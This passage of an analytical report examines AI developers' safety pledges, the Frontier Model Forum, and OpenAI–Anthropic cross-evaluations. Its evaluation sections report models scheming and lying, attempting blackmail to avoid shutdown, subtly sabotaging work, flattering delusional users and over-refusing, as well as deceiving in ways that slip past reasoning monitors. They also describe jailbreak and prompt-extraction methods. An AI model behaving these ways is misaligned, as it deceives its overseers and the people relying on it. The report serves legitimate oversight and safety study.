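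These three cases concern documents. They don't show whether companies also shortened the testing behind them, and a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late.

### Grades in 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so its index is not a neutral audit. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and used their own judgment to weight the indicators. They saw evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

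| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | Yes | D | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D | D |
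| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F | D- |

Whether a company signed at Seoul is a poor guide to its grade. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, have the same grade for safety frameworks, and neither has published one. Mistral signed and is at the bottom. The top three companies all signed, but they had started writing frameworks before anyone asked them to.

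The reviewers questioned whether even the better companies' frameworks could ever stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting the crossing of a danger threshold to the decision whether to deploy, so the panel judged its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

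The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which had signed the Seoul promise to stop, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described these changes as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

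The companies have not clearly broken their Seoul promise to stop. That promise applies when a model has passed a threshold and its safeguards have failed, and none of them appears to have announced that this has happened. The Seoul text also lets signatories revise their approach if they explain the change. Still, a framework under which a company will not commit to stopping alone is hard to reconcile with what it signed. The companies produced the frameworks that the agreement required, but they loosened the commitment to stop, which might one day have forced them to give up a product.

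### From pledge to law

Some of these promises have since become legal duties, so good conduct is harder to credit to the pledges.

- **California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million.
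- **New York's RAISE Act**, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.
- **The EU AI Act** has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A code of practice sets out one way to comply, including a safety framework and a report on each model for the regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

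A developer that released a major model without a report in 2026 would risk a fine in California, whereas Google and xAI had risked only criticism for doing so in 2025. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Those updates aren't evidence of coordination, because each company had to comply regardless of what the others did.

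Evidence from before August 2025, including Wang and colleagues' scores and the rush to meet the Seoul deadline, makes it easier to separate the effect of the promises from that of the EU's law. But the EU had already adopted the law by then, and companies may have been preparing for it.

The laws took up some promises more fully than others. They adopted the promises on frameworks and model reports almost unchanged. The promise to share information became a duty to report incidents to a government, which doesn't inform rival developers unless the government passes the warning on. The promise to stop survives mainly in the European code, whose signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. As at Seoul, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but a regulator can now challenge them.

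US federal policy has stayed voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* contrasts the European penalties with US government reviews that any company can decline to join. Fortune reported that the review framework the major developers accepted in August 2026 is private, including the models and thresholds it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has kept to it.

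### Early signs on the 2026 accord

Discussing the September 2026 accord, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He also said he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement, after consulting the industry.

In the two months that followed, nobody appears to have published an assessment of compliance. An outsider could now check some of the commitments, such as whether each company has hired an external auditor and set up the board committee. But the auditors' findings go to the board. Unless the companies volunteer more, a study like that of Wang and colleagues could confirm that all six signatories have an auditor, but not whether any auditor found a failed control.

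## What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

In the White House commitments of July 2023, each signatory agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the first seven companies signed, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The Forum is an industry nonprofit funded by its members' fees. Unlike the joint pledges, it has staff whose job is to keep the companies working together.

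### Members, board and money

The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). SpaceXAI is the only one of the five leading developers that is not a member. Mistral, Nvidia and the Chinese developers are not members either.

SpaceXAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, though its models are probably capable enough to qualify. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, and the Forum made this definition broad on purpose. The other criteria, listed in the Forum's *Membership*, are harder to meet. A company must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and commit to at least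 three years of funding. xAI had no final safety framework until August 2025. It may also never have applied. Under the repeated-game model, the smallest developer is the most likely to stay out of an agreement, and SpaceXAI has the fewest chips of the five. But its absence is weak evidence for the model, because it is a single case with several possible causes.

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 lists six directors, all from member companies, and four of them work on policy or public affairs at their companies. The founders promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" in the Forum's *Our purpose* at the 2023 launch, but the annual report does not mention one.

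The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which would fit dues of $500,000 each from four members and then six. OpenAI plans to spend about $3 million on computing every half hour in 2026. The Forum hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024, according to a tax return reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes such filings. The Forum's annual report includes no headcount. In the year to June 2024, the Forum spent $1.03 million, including about $402,000 on pay and benefits, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. This budget cannot pay for many safety researchers, so most of the technical knowledge has to come from the members' own staff.

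### How the information-sharing agreement works

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had already tried the idea on a small scale, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published threat reports.

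The Forum has not published the agreement itself, but its descriptions give the main steps.

1. A member finds something in one of three categories. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data. *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and include details of who is attacking and how. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.
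2. The member decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary.
3. The information travels through a confidential channel that the Forum designed to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Only members have access, and the Forum tries to reach the teams that work on the risk in question.
4. The companies that receive it may use it only for nine listed purposes, all to do with safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them, and they include designing tests, strengthening safeguards and creating training data to fix a known safety gap.

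If Google found a prompt that made its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it could send the prompt to the other five companies. Anthropic could then try it on Claude and train its filters to catch it, but could not use the material to make Claude better at biology in general. The Forum has not said how quickly a company must send a warning, whether all five others receive it, or who would notice if one of them misused it.

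Companies lose little by sharing a jailbreak. It doesn't delay a product, and a company that warns others can expect warnings in return. With only six members, it is easy to spot one that receives warnings but never shares any. Capabilities of concern are harder to share, because a company that describes what its unreleased model can do also shows its rivals how far ahead it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

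The Frontier Model Forum first reported progress in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared the information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None of these examples is clearly a dangerous capability. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. It did not say how many reports members had exchanged, so they might be sharing one a day or one a quarter, and one company might be supplying most of them.

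The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May 2026. A jailbreak that all six members have fixed may therefore still work on Grok, because its developer, xAI, is not a member.

### Pooling information about copied models

The best-documented use of the channel is sharing information about rivals' attempts to copy members' models. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum for this purpose.

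Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, to make a smaller and cheaper version. It becomes "adversarial" when an outsider does it covertly and against the original developer's terms, for example by sending large numbers of difficult questions and saving the reasoning in the replies. Each request can look like ordinary use. A customer banned by one company for suspicious activity may move to a competitor, so companies have good reason to share warning signs.

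The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues for stopping the practice on safety grounds, because the copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. For instance, a model distilled for coding may keep most of the skill that is useful to hackers but little of the training that made the original refuse to help them. Meserole told Congress that the danger grows if whoever made the copy then releases it openly.

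The argument is sound, but the members would want to stop copying even if it were perfectly safe, because it lets a competitor acquire cheaply what cost them billions. The collaboration, which Bloomberg called rare, shows that three fierce competitors can exchange sensitive information when they all profit. None of them had to slow down or give up a product, and the main losers were companies outside the group. Vipra and Korinek's worry about concentrated markets applies here too, since a shared defence against copying makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

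It is unclear how well the defence works. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the industry's own measures as necessary but insufficient and calls for the government to step in. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

### Comparison with cybersecurity

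American industries have run information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) since the late 1990s. The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, has thousands of member firms. If a bank finds that criminals are sending fake invoices from a particular server, it can report the server's address to FS-ISAC, which passes the warning on, often without naming the bank. Other banks can then block the address before the criminals reach them.

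AI developers find much of the information they receive harder to act on than banks do. Any bank can block an address, but a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another or work only after small changes, and a lasting fix may require retraining. The Forum's channel also links only companies so far, whereas ISACs commonly exchange warnings with government agencies. Meserole described the channel as a complement to the ISACs and noted that many developers have their own channels to the US government. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, which would also secure the Forum's role.

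Thousands of banks share information through ISACs although they compete for the same customers, which suggests that sharing doesn't depend on having few developers. A small group probably matters more for secrets that would do great damage if they leaked, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of every major model. Six companies can agree on a short list of people to trust with such a secret, which would be impossible for thousands of companies.

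### Publications and research grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026. Four of the technical reports, published from April to August 2025, cover the main parts of a safety framework: testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. The fifth, from February 2026, applies the approach to cyberattacks.

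Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had all published their frameworks before this series of reports began, so the reports cannot explain why these members have them. An earlier brief from November 2024 on the components of a framework could have helped Meta and Microsoft meet the Seoul deadline, though xAI produced a draft in time without being a member.

A May 2025 brief comes closer to a common procedure. It describes what the Forum called an "emerging industry consensus" on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. If two companies use the same threshold, outsiders can compare their decisions, and neither company gains an advantage by defining the danger more loosely. However, the companies still write their own policies, and the Forum's membership criteria don't require them to adopt its thresholds.

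One early case suggests that the briefs do little to constrain developers. On 18 March 2025 the Forum published a brief on which biological safety test results developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. A week later Google, a founding member, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 as a $12 million initiative. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million. The Forum reports more than $10 million in allocated funding but does not itemise the difference. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, originally ran the fund, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in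 June 2025 that it was closing.

One grant went to SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, on problems in laboratory work with viruses. Developers' safety teams can run it on their own models. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Tests like these are useful to all developers but unprofitable, so an industry fund is a sensible way to pay for them. But the philanthropic donors might have paid for them anyway, and the annual report does not give the companies' share of the $12 million.

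### Incident reporting

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Companies *share information* voluntarily and continuously, usually before anything has gone wrong. They *report an incident* to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, generally because the law requires it. They *respond to an incident* by containing the damage and repairing it.

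A near miss, such as a monitor stopping an AI agent from leaving its test environment, might fall below the legal threshold for a report but still be useful for other developers to hear about. The Forum argued that companies would tell their rivals less if sharing such an event triggered a duty to report it to a regulator. It also warned against deadlines so short that companies have to report before they understand what happened.

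Both points are reasonable, and they suit the Forum's members, who would have to file the reports. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for filing. A regulator could accept a short first notice within that time and a full analysis later, which would address the concern about deadlines without delaying the warning.

Two months after the brief, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Other developers running similar agents had reason to want the technical details. The Forum's publication list for that July contains a brief on multilingual testing and one on biological tools, but nothing on the breach. Members may have discussed it privately.

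### Whether members behaved differently

In the May 2026 brief, the Forum credited the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but named no company, model or safeguard that had improved. It has a fair reason to keep the details of a jailbreak confidential, but it could publish the number of warnings, or how many led to a fix, without helping an attacker.

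When the Forum launched, Harrison Dupré called it a "self-regulatory AI industry club" in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* and mocked the idea that self-regulation goes well. The Forum's later record gives that scepticism some support. To join, a company must show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, four developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. All four belong to the Forum, and none is known to have faced any consequence there.

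Of the Forum's outputs, information sharing is the most likely to have changed what members do. A company cannot patch a weakness it does not know about, and before the agreement it had less reason to expect a rival's lawyers to approve a warning. Reports about copied models, which come from outside the Forum, also support this view. How much safer any model became is unknown. The case that the publications changed members' behavior is weaker, because they mostly describe practices that members had already adopted. The research grants gave developers better tests but no obligation to act on the results.

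Members have also cooperated in more demanding ways outside the Forum. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but the Forum's publications do not include this work. By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), although developing standards is one of the Forum's three mandates.

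## Tests of each other's models and joint disclosures

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers. It went further than the Frontier Model Forum's known work because each company let a close competitor look for flaws in its models and publish what it found.

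OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies have since replaced these models.

OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' software use a model. Any customer could have tried similar tests, but could not have relaxed the safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed these safeguards for the other.

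### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI first tested how the models handled conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, which the model should follow even when a user pushes against them. OpenAI put a password in those instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for an acrostic poem that spelled it out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100%. In longer conversations where the user kept contradicting the instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3. In one scenario, the model had to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice, which the scoring oddly counted as a failure.

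OpenAI tested resistance to misuse by disguising 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, such as translating them or adding distracting instructions. An automated grader scored how harmful the replies were, and OpenAI compared the models on the most harmful tenth. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly did worst. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the replies and attributed most of that gap to the grader, which tended to mark a tactful change of subject as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success. The Claude models' one real weakness was answering harmful questions rephrased as history.

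In a milder test, the model played a maths tutor that must not give away answers. Far-fetched excuses failed, but a calm request for the full solution from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor worked on six of the seven model versions.

OpenAI tested for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, by asking the models about real people and giving them short factual questions, without web access. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

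It is hard to say whose models did better, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on how many points a wrong answer should lose. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model answers 30 of 100 questions, another answers all 100, and each gets half of its answers right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, the second model wins by 25 points to 7.5. If a wrong answer loses two points, the first model wins by −15 to −50.

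The last group of tests checked for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by breaking rules or deceiving people. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, built 13 scenarios that tempted a model to misbehave and checked whether it lied about what it had done. In one, the model could access a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, although using it would give a much better result. Each model went through every scenario 100 times. Scheming rates averaged below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, and OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning on than off.

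Some models wrote in their reasoning that the scenario might be a test. Models may behave better when they identify a scenario as a possible test, so the true rates of misbehavior could be higher.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on automation. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, AI agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Researchers also hand-wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could do harm, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down.

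In misuse tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to give detailed help with dangerous requests, including some about weapons. A direct request was often enough to get this help. o3 was sometimes too cautious, refusing inappropriately in about 4% of some extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, affected every model except o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. In the worst conversations, a simulated user expressed paranoid or delusional beliefs, and the model pushed back at first but later began to agree. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often.

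All the models would attempt blackmail if the scenario gave them a strong enough reason and a clear opportunity. The Claude models were the most successful at subtle sabotage, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. After Anthropic adjusted for this, o4-mini looked relatively good at subtle sabotage. No model seemed severely misaligned, and Anthropic's researchers were more worried about misuse and sycophancy than about a model escaping control.

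### What a competitor's test adds

A developer designs tests around the failures it has thought of. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test. OpenAI found that most of Anthropic's tests covered areas OpenAI was already working on, but a few, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, did not.

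Running a test on an unfamiliar model also exposes faults in the test. OpenAI's grader made mistakes about every model, but more about Claude, which tends to decline less bluntly. If OpenAI had tested only its own models, it would have had less reason to notice the grader's mistakes.

A rival's praise is also more credible than a company's own. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of its measures. Criticism of a rival deserves more suspicion and should be judged in light of the test methods. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, which if anything favoured Claude. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, and its text-based setup may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons.

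All six models were already on sale, so the tests could not delay a launch. Each company chose what to test, they agreed on no failing score, and neither promised to act on the results. Testing only released models did keep each company from learning how close the competition was, but it left unexamined the period before release, when the risk to a developer's own staff and systems is highest.

### What changed afterwards

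OpenAI wrote in its report that GPT-5, launched in early August, had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. The exercise probably had little to do with this, since Anthropic ran its tests in June and July, shortly before the launch. OpenAI gave part of the credit to a new training technique and did not attribute any particular change to the exercise. It also wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing priorities.

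Anthropic published its test materials and later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. With a tool like this, a developer can audit a rival's public model without negotiating first, and so can an outsider. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. It does not appear to have credited either step to OpenAI's findings.

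Before the two reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety tests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Even so, developers can evidently punish each other when they want to, though none is known to have done so over xAI's late safety report on Grok 4.

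### The second round that never happened

The two companies tried to repeat the exercise in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) relayed in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* that lawyers for both sides discussed a legally binding agreement giving each company API access to the other's commercially released models, but not to unreleased ones. Each would promise not to keep the other's data.

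In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) says the deal reached the contract stage and then fell through for unknown reasons. Ehsan writes for investors and was relying on a podcast's account of the reporting. One of the two obstacles Ehsan suggests is distillation, since a tester could save the other company's model's answers and use them to train its own model. The promise not to keep data looks meant to prevent this, although it would be hard to verify.

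The other is legal liability. If a rival documents a danger and the company sells the model anyway, injured customers can later show that the company knew. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said the liability "would be enormous". He meant this as a reason such tests would work, and it probably is one, but it may also lead a company's lawyers to advise against signing. The 2025 exercise imposed no duty to act, but a formal contract would have made a warning harder to ignore. Ehsan concludes that only a rule binding every developer would solve the problem, because a company that volunteers takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid.

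The failure suggests that keeping the group small is not enough to secure a testing agreement. Only two companies were involved, they had tested each other's models before, and the new plan again covered only commercially available models. An agreement among more developers would be harder to reach, because five companies testing one another would need ten bilateral contracts or one that suited all five.

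No second round appears to have taken place by early December 2026, and there is no public sign of a similar exchange with Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Evaluators who don't sell models have no use for a developer's secrets, so they may be a better way to deal with the problem of distillation.

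### Research papers across company lines

In a 2025 paper, staff of several rival developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that reading a model's written reasoning is an effective but fragile way to catch scheming. The cross-tests illustrated this fragility. o3 usually wrote plainly that it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided any language of deception while deceiving. A monitor that looks for open admissions would therefore usually catch o3 but often miss Opus 4.

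Anthropic has also published work by participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. The findings could help a developer clarify its written rules for a model.

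Such papers spread useful knowledge and require almost nothing from the authors' employers. But the authors cannot make commitments for their companies, so a joint paper is weak evidence that the companies have agreed on anything.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Developers have also issued public warnings together. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

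A statement on 5 December involved only OpenAI and Anthropic, and they had something to hide. Each had been testing unreleased models and had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI posted the joint text on their own websites. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a patch to one company's software would not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms. They described four steps:

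1. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.
2. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.
3. They brought forward the move of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.
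4. They began strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government had spoken first, in two conflicting notices on 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced the discoveries and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive ...". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes both notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements to calm the markets.

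In July, Anthropic had openly published two attacks on its own, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so the secrecy in December was probably a response to the danger, not simply company habit.

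It is less clear how far the two companies coordinated with each other. The government was talking to both and could have arranged all of this by asking each to keep quiet. Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell whether they discussed their findings before officials brought them together. Each might well have reported its findings and stayed silent even if the other had found nothing.

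Still, if both companies had found the same weakness, which is unclear from the statement, each company's silence was useful only as long as the other also kept quiet. That is closer to mutual restraint than anything in the joint pledges. Having few companies involved also helps, since every extra company that knows a secret could leak it. The advantage disappears once someone else makes the same discovery, and the statement includes a warning that "American labs are not the only research labs".

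### Why secrecy was easier than delaying a release

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by keeping the method of breaking encryption private. They could not have sold it to customers, so they lost only the scientific credit for the details. By contrast, a company that delays a model loses revenue and perhaps its lead.

A remedy was also available. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), had observed that the world was already moving to post-quantum algorithms, and that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The companies therefore had to speed up a change they had already planned. Secrecy is also needed only until enough of the internet has switched, while nobody knows how long a pause on a dangerous model would have to last.

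Both companies rely on encryption, so a successful attack could hurt them. In the race models, developers take the most care over dangers that could hurt them directly. If either company had published its method, the other would have known the same day. It is much harder to confirm that a rival has slowed research inside its data center.

Neither company agreed to slow its research. In their statement, they argued against doing so, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They limited what they would publish and what their models would help with, but they can keep building models that are better at finding such weaknesses. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Few other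 people can check whether the danger is as limited as the companies say.

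## Release timing and safety testing under competition

Competition is likely to weaken safety testing most when a developer is about to release a model, because delay is expensive. Release dates are public, but how long testing took is harder to find out. Developers publish what they tested for and what they found, but rarely say when the tests began and ended. Most of the known figures for testing time come from leaks.

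### Bing, Bard and GPT-4

The first rush to launch competing chatbots followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, and a day later Microsoft presented a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope. Microsoft let a limited group try Bing straight away, and in long conversations the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and threatened other users. Ten days after the launch Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, saying that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

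Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came close to admitting that the company had timed a launch against a rival when he told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Google limited Bard to selected outside testers for 43 days before opening it to the public on 21 March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard had warned against launching it, and that a senior manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready. Google responded that responsible AI remained a top priority.

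OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and allowed six months for safety evaluation, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In the model's system card, OpenAI named racing between developers as one danger of the launch. Forecasters it had consulted predicted that waiting another six months would help avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 anyway, the same day that Anthropic released its first Claude. Microsoft then revealed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, so members of the public had been using it for five weeks before its official release.

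### From months to days

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic dangers into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to OpenAI's system card, outside experts had already been testing versions of GPT-4o since early March.

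In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days to test new models, where it had once allowed months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week to check o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. One current tester called the approach "reckless", City AM noted.

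OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Four days after the story ran, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, and a spokesperson pointed to it when the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story. OpenAI's announcement of the new version described a growing set of automated tests designed to keep up with more frequent releases.

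Better tools probably explain some of the change. A modest upgrade needs fewer new tests than GPT-4 did, and software can quickly run tests that experts once ran by hand. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A few days of testing would probably have missed them, however good the tools.

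Leaks are also a skewed sample, because people who think a launch was rushed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think the testing was adequate. Developers don't routinely publish testing times, so outsiders can't tell whether the leaked cases are typical or whether OpenAI tests for less time than its rivals.

Anthropic faced similar pressure in February 2025, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei. Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff worried that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei refused, saying they would not do a good job. The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful", given the competition. He is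 the main source for the story, which flatters him, but it suggests how much pressure even a week's delay can put on a company.

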